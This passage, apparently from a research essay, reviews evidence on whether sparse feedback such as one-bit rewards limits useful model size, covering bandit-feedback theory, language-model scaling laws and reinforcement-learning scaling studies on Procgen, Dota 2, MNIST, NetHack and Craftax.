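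*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where larger networks need fewer examples, even though each label carries one bit and the rule to be learned is tiny. Suppose that 4 out of 50 switches control a light bulb, and flipping any of the four always changes whether the bulb is on. The learner sees random settings of all 50 switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to find the four that matter. There are 230,300 possible sets of four, so naming the right one takes 17.8 bits, which nine parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. An exhaustive search would almost certainly identify the set from 25 examples.

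This problem is very hard for gradient descent, because any guess that gets only some of the four switches right predicts the bulb no better than chance. Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs on problems of this kind, varying the network's hidden layer from 10 to 100,000 units and the training data from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and after fewer updates.

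They explain the benefit of width as a parallel search. Each unit starts with random connections to the switches, and in a few units those connections happen to make the relevant switches easier to detect. A wider network is more likely to contain such a unit. They proved a version of this trade-off for a particular way of setting the initial connections. With n switches of which 4 matter, a network whose width does not depend on n can learn the rule from a number of examples that grows roughly as n⁵. If the width grows as n⁴, the number of examples needs to grow only as n² log n.

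This is a counterexample to the last step of the storage argument. The extra units helped during the search, even though a far smaller network could have held the answer. The problem is an extreme case, chosen because it is very hard for gradient descent, so the result shows what can happen, not what usually does. Edelman and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on 16 real classification tasks with tabular data, and width almost always helped, including on small samples of the data.

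**Image labels.** The 1.2 million ImageNet training labels contain 10 bits each, or about 12 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, 6 million parameters could store them. Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network that already had 60 million parameters, ten times as many.

*DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) trained much larger networks on the same labels with no other data. ViT-B (about 86 million parameters) classified 83.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The larger ViT-H reached 84.7 per cent at the same image resolution, and a version with a billion parameters reached 84.9. The last 0.2 points are weak evidence, since changing the training settings raised ViT-H to 85.2 per cent. But the gain from ViT-B to ViT-H is substantial, even though ViT-B already had well over the capacity needed to store every label.

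ViT-H did worse under older training methods. Its best earlier score with these labels at this resolution was 80.1 per cent, below what the smaller ViT-B achieved with the new method. The labels stayed the same, and the improvement came from changes to the training procedure, including a different loss function and a simpler set of random alterations to the pictures. From the earlier results alone, someone might have wrongly concluded that 10 bits per picture were too few for so large a network.

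Images contain far more information than their labels, and a network can use that extra information to learn which features go with which label. This weakens the comparison with a reward for text that the model wrote itself. It matters less for the comparison with video-game agents, which also receive images along with their few bits of feedback.

### What learning theory proves about right-or-wrong feedback

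An ImageNet label also differs from a reward in that it reveals the correct answer. Learning theorists have studied how much harder learning becomes with bandit feedback, where the learner guesses one of K labels and finds out only whether the guess was right.

Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared the number of mistakes a learner makes when it is told only whether each answer is right with the number it makes when it is given the correct label. For any fixed class of candidate rules in which at least one rule is always correct, right-or-wrong feedback leads to at most 8K log K times as many mistakes as full labels, where K is the number of possible labels. For some classes of candidate rules, it leads to at least (K − 1)/2 times as many.

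To derive the lower figure, suppose each picture's label is unrelated to the labels of the other pictures. A learner that sees the correct label makes at most one mistake per picture, because it can remember the answer. A learner that is told only that a guess is wrong has to eliminate labels one at a time. With K labels, it makes (K − 1)/2 mistakes per picture on average before it finds the right one, or about 500 with 1,000 labels. The general upper limit for 1,000 labels is about 55,000, so the theorem leaves a wide range between the two figures.

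Counting bits gives much the same answer because, by Patel's formula, being told the correct label provides nearly K times as much information as being told whether a guess among K equally likely labels was right.

A learner needs fewer examples if it already has some idea of the answer. Guessing at random among K labels finds the correct one about once in K attempts, so learning one label this way takes about K examples. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a better method, which first learns to narrow the possibilities to a list of K/2 labels, then K/4, and so on, and guesses only from the current list. The paper proves that the number of examples needed depends on how many alternative labels the class of rules leaves open, added up over different inputs. This result is accurate up to logarithmic factors and again assumes that some rule in the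 class is perfect. If the class allows only three plausible labels for each picture, the other 997 add almost nothing to the number of examples needed.

The price can nearly vanish when no rule is perfect and the learner only has to come close to the best one. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, gave a method that gets within ε of the best error rate in a finite class H with a number of examples proportional to

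(K⁹ + 1/ε²) · log |H|,

where |H| is the number of rules in the class. With full labels the number is proportional to log |H|/ε². As ε shrinks, 1/ε² comes to dominate K⁹, and right-or-wrong feedback costs only a constant factor more. In practice this takes extreme precision. With just 10 labels, K⁹ is a billion, and 1/ε² does not catch up until ε is about 0.00003.

*The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on learning from a sequence of guesses, showed that the size of the class matters too. Over T rounds, the poorer feedback adds almost no mistakes for classes with fewer than about √(KT) rules, but large classes make up to √K times as many excess mistakes. Neural networks count as large classes, since even ten 16-bit parameters have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings, although many of these may compute the same function.

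None of these theorems includes the number of parameters, but they have a rough implication for it. A network of P parameters with b bits each can represent at most 2^(bP) different rules, so log |H| is at most bP. If some setting of the parameters is perfect, the standard guarantee for full labels requires a number of examples proportional to bP/ε, and right-or-wrong feedback multiplies that by up to about K. For a fixed number of examples, the largest network with a guarantee is therefore up to about K times smaller. This is the closest the theory comes to Millidge's claim, and it resembles Hinton's older argument about overfitting.

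But a network that is too large for the guarantee may still learn well. The ImageNet networks had far more parameters than such a guarantee would cover, and in the light-bulb problem wider networks needed fewer examples, the opposite of what the formula suggests. The theorems also describe the best possible learning algorithm for a given class of rules, even if no computer could run it in a reasonable time. Gradient descent is much more limited, but the light-bulb experiments show that a larger network can make up for some of its limitations.

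## How does model size pay off in next-token prediction?

Researchers have measured the benefit of larger models much more thoroughly for next-token prediction than for any other training method. Those measurements serve as a dense-signal baseline for judging RL, and they show how much the benefit of extra parameters depends on the amount of data available.

### The scaling law

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and modelled the loss, or average surprise per token, as

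L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the unpredictability of the text itself. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure and refitted the formula:

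L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The formula gives loss in nats, and one nat equals 1.44 bits. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the loss is 1.97 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token, close to Ord's estimate of 3 bits. E accounts for 2.62 of those bits. If the fit is right, more parameters and data could reduce the model's loss by only about 0.2 bits per token.

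The compute-optimal size follows from the formula. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, and for a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/6N and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, 1 per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1 per cent more data. Solving for N gives

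N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent b in N = a · C^b is therefore β/(α+β), or 0.51 with the refitted values. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the optimum is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with the same compute budget used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

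### Why the early estimates disagreed

Gopher was so large because developers followed an older estimate of the exponent b. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had estimated it at 0.73 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. If compute grows a thousandfold, the best model becomes about 155 times larger with an exponent of 0.73, but only about 32 times larger with 0.5.

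Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had used the wrong learning-rate schedule, which controls how update size changes during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Copying Kaplan's set-up on one dataset gave an exponent of 0.84, similar to the 0.88 Kaplan's team found before adjusting for batch size. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period of small updates that had taken up too much of the small models' training, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the schedule to the length of training, as Hoffmann's team had suggested, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser for each model size gave 0.50, even without that change to the schedule.

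Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model's parameters. In very small test models, Pearce and Song got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. The two explanations differ on how much of the gap comes from counting, but both support an exponent near 0.5. Both also show that details unrelated to the learning signal can badly distort an exponent measured on small networks.

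Later estimates of the exponent have stayed near 0.5. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Hoffmann's data under three interpretations of the models' parameter counts, which differed by up to 15 per cent, and found an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter each time. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted a more flexible law to two sets of training runs. Their fits imply exponents of about 0.55 for one set and 0.46 for the other, so as compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter falls in the first case and rises in the second. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that a law that includes training steps and batch size implied quite different optimal sizes from a direct fit of Hoffmann's formula.

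Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent b is 0.5 for a general reason. In their account, limited width and limited depth each add an error, one inversely proportional to width and the other to depth. The number of parameters N grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the total error from limited size shrinks as N^(−1/3). They derive the same power for training data, and equal powers make b 0.5. Different data or architectures would then change only the coefficients. This is a hypothesis, though it fits Hoffmann's runs and one other large set of runs.

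Developers now often train models much smaller than the compute-optimal size because small models are cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median standard model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter, about fifty times Chinchilla's ratio. The size of a deployed model is therefore a poor guide to how many parameters its training signal could support.

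### What happens when data runs short

Suppose only 20 billion tokens are available. Besiroglu's version of the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.356 | 2.245 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.356 | 2.205 |

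The first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.197, the second by 0.088 and the third by 0.040. With 20 billion training tokens, even an infinitely large model would not get below 2.173. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens would reach 2.131, so ten times as much data would lower its loss more than any number of extra parameters could.

Larger models learn more from each token, as Kaplan and colleagues also found. By the same formula, the 10-billion-parameter model needs only 6 billion tokens to match the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion. It uses three times as much compute to do so, which makes sense only if data is scarcer than compute.

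The formula probably understates how much a data shortage reduces the value of parameters. It adds the two terms, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.197 whether there are a million training tokens or a trillion. If this were right, a scarce signal would raise the loss without making extra parameters less useful, which would contradict Millidge's premise.

Videau and colleagues checked this by estimating, without assuming a particular law, how the benefit of parameters changes with the amount of data. They found that extra parameters generally reduce the loss more when there is more data. Their law allows for this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

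L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula, but Videau and colleagues' two main sets of runs gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. Hoffmann's own data gave a value much closer to 1, so the strength of the interaction varies. The new fits also lowered E, in one case almost to zero. Videau and colleagues' runs are too small to separate a permanent floor from a slowly shrinking error, so they don't conclude that text is fully predictable. The figure of 2.62 unavoidable bits per token is uncertain for the same reason.

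Huang and colleagues fitted a law of the same kind to ordinary language models and to a modified design. For ordinary models, the law predicts that going from 50 million to 500 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.34 with 20 billion training tokens, 0.30 with 6 billion and 0.20 with 0.6 billion. The last figure is an extrapolation, since none of their runs had so little data per parameter. Based on these figures, cutting the data by a factor of 33 removes about two fifths of the benefit of a larger model.

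**Repeating the same text.** Developers who run out of text can train on it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, according to a summary by Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*. Huang and colleagues build on Muennighoff's formula, in which R passes over U different tokens are worth

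U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

fresh tokens. R* determines how quickly repeats lose value, and even endless repetition is worth no more than 1 + R* passes over fresh text. In Huang's fit, R* increases with the number of different tokens per parameter, so a larger model gets less out of repeating the same text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied a much more severe data shortage, with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss, which Muennighoff's formula cannot represent. Extra parameters helped little, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even with the number of passes tuned for each size.

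Larger models kept improving once the team tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best values were up to about 30 times the usual one. With N in billions, the loss then followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43.

Better training let the larger models keep improving. But by this formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of the floor, so making the models even larger would help little.

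Storage capacity doesn't explain these gains. At a loss of about 3.5 nats per token, or about 5 bits, storing the whole text would take about a billion bits. A model with 500 million parameters could hold that at 2 bits per parameter, but the fitted loss still falls by about 0.05 between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43, the floor that the formula predicts for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight models, and it also got a loss below that floor. This shows that a small network can represent a better solution than the one ordinary training found on the same 200 million tokens.

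### What if only some predictions get feedback?

The scaling law also suggests that a sparser learning signal makes the best model for a given compute budget smaller. Suppose only a fraction s of the tokens provide feedback, but the model still spends compute on all of them. Then sD replaces D in the loss formula, and the best size is multiplied by s^b. The coefficient falls but the exponent b stays the same, much as in Hilton and colleagues' RL results. If 3 per cent of tokens provide feedback and b is about 0.5, the best model is about a sixth of the size it would be if every token did.

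Pearce and colleagues provide a partial test, using recordings of people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*. They trained some models to predict the next image (world modelling) and others to predict the player's next action (imitation learning, or behaviour cloning). Neither kind of training used a reward. In one set-up, both kinds of model received 540 tokens for each image and 16 for each action. The world model got feedback on the image tokens, which were 97 per cent of its input, and the imitation model only on the action tokens, which were 3 per cent.

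With 10¹⁹ operations of compute, the best world model had 110 million parameters and the best imitation model 11 million. With 10¹⁸ operations, the figures were 27 million and 2 million. The best imitation model, which learned from the sparser signal, was 10 to 14 times smaller than the best world model, a larger difference than the factor of six given by the simple calculation.

The exponents varied as well. Pearce and colleagues preferred to estimate them from the best model observed at each budget, but they could not do this for the imitation model with 540 image tokens because its training curves had not levelled off. The loss formula gave an estimate in every case:

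| What the model predicts | Input per image | b from best models | b from loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Next action | 540 tokens | – | 0.32 |
| Next action | One combined input | 0.66 | 0.47 |

When the loss formula is used for both images and actions, switching from images to actions lowers the exponent from 0.78 to 0.32. The switch made feedback sparser, but it also made the targets less detailed. An image token can take 4,096 values, while the same action, such as walking forward, fits many different situations. Pearce and colleagues imitated both changes in small models trained on Shakespeare. They gave feedback on only one character in 16 and replaced the correct character with one of two broad classes, so each piece of feedback carried at most one bit. Together, these changes lowered the exponent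 from 0.63 to 0.15, so this result does not show how much of the drop came from sparsity alone.

The small size of the best models is hard to explain by a lack of bits alone, given the last row of the table. The model in that row learned from the same kind of action labels, but a small image-processing network first condensed each image into a single input. The best models were considerably larger than with 540 image tokens, and the exponent was higher by either estimate. Each label carried as much information as before, but the main network processed only one input per label instead of 556. It therefore used a different amount of compute per label, which depends on the architecture as well as the task.

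The way text is divided into tokens matters too. In a small language experiment, Pearce and colleagues found an exponent of 0.66 when models predicted single characters and 0.44 when they predicted the longer tokens used by GPT-2. A character usually carries less information than a longer token, so in this experiment the exponent was higher when each prediction carried fewer bits.

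## How does model size pay off when an agent learns from reward alone?

Next-token prediction has a loss that falls smoothly as models grow, so researchers can fit a formula to it. An agent trained on reward has no such loss. Researchers usually measure its performance by episode return, the total reward in an episode, which can rise unevenly for reasons unrelated to learning. In StarPilot, the agent earns one point per enemy and ten more for finishing the level. Reaching a return of 5 or 10 takes real skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent that can do that needs little more to reach 15 or 20. A curve of return against compute is therefore steep in some places and flat in others.

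Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by using compute as the measure. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same return. Suppose reaching a return of 15 takes at least 10¹⁶ operations. Every agent with a return of 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶, including one that took 4 × 10¹⁶ operations because its network was the wrong size. However, this definition can't be used to predict what return a larger run will achieve.

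They applied it to three groups of tasks:

- **Procgen.** They used CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode. In FruitBot a robot gains points for fruit, loses more for other objects and gets a large bonus at the end. Networks had 20,000 to 10 million parameters and trained for 200 million interactions (single steps in the game).
- **Dota 2.** Agents played the one-against-one version for up to 82.6 billion interactions, with networks of 512 to 134 million parameters.
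- **MNIST.** The network sees a handwritten digit, names it, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training lasted about 34 million digits.

All the agents learned by PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, or a close relative of it.

### The law and the best size

After an initial period, which they left out of the fit, intrinsic performance I followed

I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec/E)^αE.

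N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions (in Hoffmann's formula, E is the unpredictability of text). The other letters are constants fitted for each task. The size term (Nc/N)^αN is the shortfall due to the network's limited size, and the experience term (Ec/E)^αE is the shortfall due to limited practice. The formula has the same form as the law for text, except that it has no floor.

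The best size follows in the same way too. Compute is proportional to N times E, so in suitable units E = C/N, and the law becomes

I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec·N/C)^αE.

For a fixed budget C, a larger network shrinks the size term but gets less practice, which raises the experience term. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

αN · (Nc/N)^αN = αE · (Ec·N/C)^αE.

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives N ∝ C^b, with b = αE/(αN + αE). In the hard mode of StarPilot, αN is 0.453 and αE is 0.533, so b is 0.54.

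The exponent b was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for the Procgen games, between 0.66 and 0.80 for MNIST, and about 0.76 for Dota 2. For text it is close to 0.5. Hilton and colleagues advise against taking their exact figures literally, because they took the results for several compute budgets from snapshots of a single long run, instead of giving each budget its own learning-rate schedule, and because the Dota 2 result rests on one random seed. Kaplan's team had used a similar method on text and got 0.73. Hilton and colleagues say careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every domain, but they consider their own results inconclusive.

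They are more confident about the coefficient, because it varies by orders of magnitude. Their fitted formulas give the following best sizes for 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations:

| Task | Best size, in parameters | Operations to process one input |
|---|---|---|
| Text (Hoffmann's formula) | 27 million | 53 million |
| Small images | 2.3 million | 4.7 million |
| StarPilot, easy | 690,000 | 64 million |
| StarPilot, hard | 400,000 | 37 million |
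| CoinRun, easy | 190,000 | 18 million |
| CoinRun, hard | 350,000 | 32 million |
| FruitBot, easy | 140,000 | 13 million |
| FruitBot, hard | 360,000 | 34 million |
| Dota 2 | 140,000 | 280,000 |

The text model has 39 to 190 times as many parameters as the RL networks. The image model has only 3 to 17 times as many, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of generative model. The text model is also an extrapolation, since the smallest model used to fit Hoffmann's formula had 70 million parameters.

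The comparison changes for Procgen when size is measured in operations per pass, as in the last column. The best Procgen networks are then in the same range as the text model and larger than the image model. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it uses each parameter in many calculations. Hilton and colleagues count about 93 operations per parameter for one pass through the Procgen networks, against roughly 2 in a language model. They suggest operations per pass as the better measure of size when architectures differ a lot, and found that it also brought their results for wider and deeper networks much closer together.

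Much of the Procgen agents' apparent smallness therefore comes from how convolutional networks use their parameters, and a shortage of reward bits isn't needed to explain that part. This doesn't explain Dota 2, whose network uses each parameter about as often as a language model does but whose best size is still tiny. At this budget, the best Dota 2 agent trains for about 550,000 interactions per parameter, while a text model would train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

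### Longer horizons make the best network smaller

Hilton and colleagues think the remaining gap is due to horizon length, which is how far back a method gives credit for a reward. They tested this with the MNIST task, where they could change the horizon without changing anything else.

Normally, the network's answer to one digit affects only the reward for that digit. The modified learning method also credits each answer with the rewards for later digits, weighting the reward k digits later by γ^k. The horizon h sets γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). With h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With h = 256, γ is 0.992 and rewards from hundreds of later digits also count.

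The digits come up at random, so the later rewards have nothing to do with the answer. They are pure noise, and the noise added to each answer's credit has a variance of

¼ · (h + 1/h − 2) · Var(r),

where Var(r) is the variance of a single reward. This is zero for h = 1, 3.5 times Var(r) for h = 16 and 63.5 times Var(r) for h = 256. The update also has some variance of its own, because a batch contains only some of the possible digits and answers. The total is therefore a fixed part plus a part that grows almost in proportion to h.

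Averaging over a larger batch can remove the added noise. If the variance is c times as large, the batch must be c times as large to compensate. The number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should then be A + B·h, a straight line with a nonzero intercept. Hilton and colleagues measured how many digits each network needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the training images, and the results followed such lines closely. The fit was worse for short horizons and for larger networks, and at the very shortest horizons, lengthening the horizon helped a little, which they put down to imperfect settings.

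When the horizon h is large, B·h outweighs A, so doubling the horizon doubles the training needed at every network size. Each network size is then optimal at twice the compute, which lowers the coefficient but leaves the exponent b unchanged. If b is 0.7, a horizon ten times as long makes the best network for a fixed budget about five times smaller. The measured exponent fell from 0.80 to 0.66 as the horizon grew, but at long horizons the larger networks had not trained long enough to reach the efficient frontier, so the exponents measured there are probably underestimates.

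This matters for Millidge's argument because the rewards carried the same information at h = 256 as at h = 1. In both cases, the network received feedback after every digit on whether it had been right. The difference was how hard it was to tell which answer had earned which reward. A long delay before the reward usually means both few bits and poor credit assignment. Here, poor credit assignment was enough to make the best-performing network smaller, with no loss of bits.

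It is less clear how much of the gap horizon length explains. For a budget of 8.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, the fitted formulas give an optimal MNIST network size of 1.6 million parameters at h = 1 and 0.5 million at h = 256. The best Dota 2 network for the same budget has about 4,000 parameters. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the relevant horizon in a real game is the delay between the actions an agent is currently learning and their rewards, and that this delay may grow as the agent learns subtler skills. The toy MNIST task can't test this because its steps are independent and it needs no exploration.

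### More parameters with the same experience

With a fixed compute budget, a larger network gets less training experience, so the best size for that budget reflects the effects of both network size and amount of experience. Millidge's claim is about making the network larger while keeping the amount of experience fixed.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) compared network sizes on all 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a standard network and versions with about 4 and 16 times as many parameters, each for 200 million steps. The larger networks scored higher and also did better on new levels after training on only 500 levels. A smaller network of a type common in earlier work on Atari games almost completely failed to train. The benefit varied by game, but over the whole set, extra parameters clearly helped agents that learned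 from reward alone.

The benefit runs out, though. Hilton and colleagues used their law to extrapolate the hard mode of StarPilot to an infinitely wide network. It would match the final performance of their largest network, with 10 million parameters, after about half as many interactions. Their fitted constants allow the same comparison for other sizes. Each row shows how long an infinitely wide network would have to practise to match a network of the given size after 200 million interactions:

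| Parameters | Equivalent practice for an infinitely wide network |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14 million interactions |
| 1 million | 49 million |
| 10 million | 107 million |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 157 million |
| No limit | 200 million |

The first tenfold increase in model size helps as much as 3.6 times the practice would, the second as much as 2.2 times, and the third as much as 1.5 times. All further growth combined helps less than 1.3 times the practice would. A network with 100 million parameters is already large enough to hold most of the information it gets from reward.

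Text models also saturate when their data is fixed, as the example with 20 billion tokens showed, but saturation begins at a different point in RL. In StarPilot, the size and experience terms are equal at about 1.3 million parameters for 200 million interactions, or about 150 interactions per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text.

Even with unlimited size, these agents would learn much more slowly than people. A person playing a slowed-down StarPilot can reach a return of about 20 after a few episodes, while the infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions, roughly 10,000 times as many as the person. Hilton and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because people already know how to recognise objects on a screen. For Dota 2, where the agent receives a structured description of the game instead of pixels, they estimate a factor of 100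 to 1,000.

Running the game also takes compute, which is a practical reason to use a larger network than the compute formula suggests. If one step of the game takes as much compute as running a network with Ne parameters, the total compute is proportional to (N + Ne)·E. Enlarging the network tenfold, from a tenth of Ne to Ne, then raises the compute per step only from 1.1 to 2 units. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually wasteful to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment.

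### The nearest tests of a one-bit signal

CoinRun comes closest to the signal that Millidge has in mind, since every episode ends with 10 points or none. Cobbe and colleagues found that an agent that could not see the screen could still average 5 points, which means it got the coin half the time. At that success rate, the result of an episode carries a full bit of information. The result carries less as success becomes more predictable, and Hilton and colleagues' agents succeeded in nearly every episode for most of their training.

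The best network size still grew with compute, with exponents of 0.46 in easy mode and 0.43 in hard mode. Because CoinRun has only two outcomes, Hilton and colleagues could also check this without using intrinsic performance. They used the ratio of failures to successes, which fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. Halving the ratio therefore took about four to six times the compute. When they refitted the law to this ratio, the exponents for the best size changed to 0.53 and 0.48, on either side of the usual figure for text. By both measures, the best network size grew with compute even though each episode gave at most one bit of signal.

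The other two Procgen games give points more often, and their agents had the same range of networks, learning method and number of interactions. In the table above, CoinRun doesn't have the smallest best networks, as it should if the number of reward bits determined the best size. FruitBot's best network is slightly smaller than CoinRun's in easy mode, and in hard mode the best networks for all three games have between 350,000 and 400,000 parameters. Only StarPilot in easy mode has a clearly larger one. This is weak evidence because the games also differ in what the agent has to see and do, but it doesn't support a simple rule that more reward bits mean a larger best network.

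When a right-or-wrong reward replaces the label in the MNIST task, the result of each guess carries 0.47 bits of information at the start of training, compared with 3.3 bits for the label.

With a horizon of 1 and 8.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, the best MNIST network has about 10 million parameters. Hoffmann's formula, again extrapolated, gives about 8 million for text. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so its labels contain about 200,000 bits in total. A network with 100,000 parameters could store them at 2 bits per parameter, but the best network is a hundred times larger. A smaller network would have trained on more digits for the same compute, and so received more bits of reward, but it would have performed worse.

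This is direct evidence against the inference that few bits of feedback call for a small network, at least for an easy task in which every answer is scored immediately. But the images supply information too, as in the ImageNet experiments, and Hilton and colleagues measured accuracy only on the training images. They also didn't train the same networks on the labels, so we can't tell whether the poorer feedback made the best size smaller.

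In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained agents with both kinds of signal in NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. Some agents learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, so they received the correct action at every step. Others learned from the game score alone. For the imitators, the exponent of the best model size was 0.61 when judged by loss and 0.51 when judged by score. For the RL agents, it was 0.43.

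The lower exponent may not mean much, because it depends on the fitting method. Those exponents come from finding the best network at each compute budget. When Tuyls and colleagues instead fitted one formula to all the runs, they got about 0.6 for both kinds of agent. They also had only one training run for each point in the RL results, and the RL agents used a different architecture. The two fits give very different forecasts of what an RL agent would need to match an average human player. One forecast is 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions, and the other is 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions.

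### Predicting larger runs

A fitted law is more convincing if it predicts runs that were not used to fit it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) focuses on such predictions, using StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. In Craftax, an agent earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time it completes each of 65 achievements in an episode, plus small rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, *Craftax*, 2024). This feedback is sparser than a reward at every step but much richer than CoinRun's.

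Zheng and colleagues used A2C, a simple method in which the network learns both what to do and how much reward to expect. They first searched for the best batch size and learning rate at seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations, trying 49 combinations on four network sizes at each budget. The best batch size grew steadily with compute, but the best learning rate hardly changed. They then used these settings to train networks of many sizes at each of six budgets, with ten random seeds for every size, and took the peak of a curve fitted through the results as the best size.

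Model size, M, was measured as the number of operations spent on each frame of the game during training, which avoids the problem with convolutional networks. Total compute, C, is then M times the number of frames. The best M for a given C grew as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax.

With an exponent of 0.44, a hundred times the compute makes the best network 100^0.44, or about 7.6, times as large, and it trains on 100/7.6, or about 13, times as many frames. With the exponent of 0.5 for text, both would grow tenfold. Extra compute for an agent that learns from reward should therefore go slightly more to practice and slightly less to size than it would for a text model. The result for StarPilot is also lower than Hilton and colleagues' 0.54 and 0.65, perhaps because Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings for each budget. Similar tuning lowered the exponent for text.

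Return has the uneven scale already described, so Zheng and colleagues measured performance with a version of the Elo ratings used in chess. Every agent played the same 1,024 instances of the game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won it, and the win rates determined the ratings. Ratings rose by about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent beats one trained with a tenth of the compute on about four out of five instances.

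They then fitted the laws to budgets up to 10¹⁷ operations and checked them at 10¹⁸:

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted best size | +31% | +3% |
| Win rate lost by using the predicted size | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Error in predicted performance, as a win rate | +5.8 points | −6.4 points |

In StarPilot, a model almost a third off the best size performed only slightly worse, because the curve is flat near its peak. In one final run per game at 10¹⁹ operations, both agents fell about 80 points short of their predicted ratings, equivalent to 11 percentage points of win rate. The laws were useful at that scale, but they slightly overestimated performance in both games.

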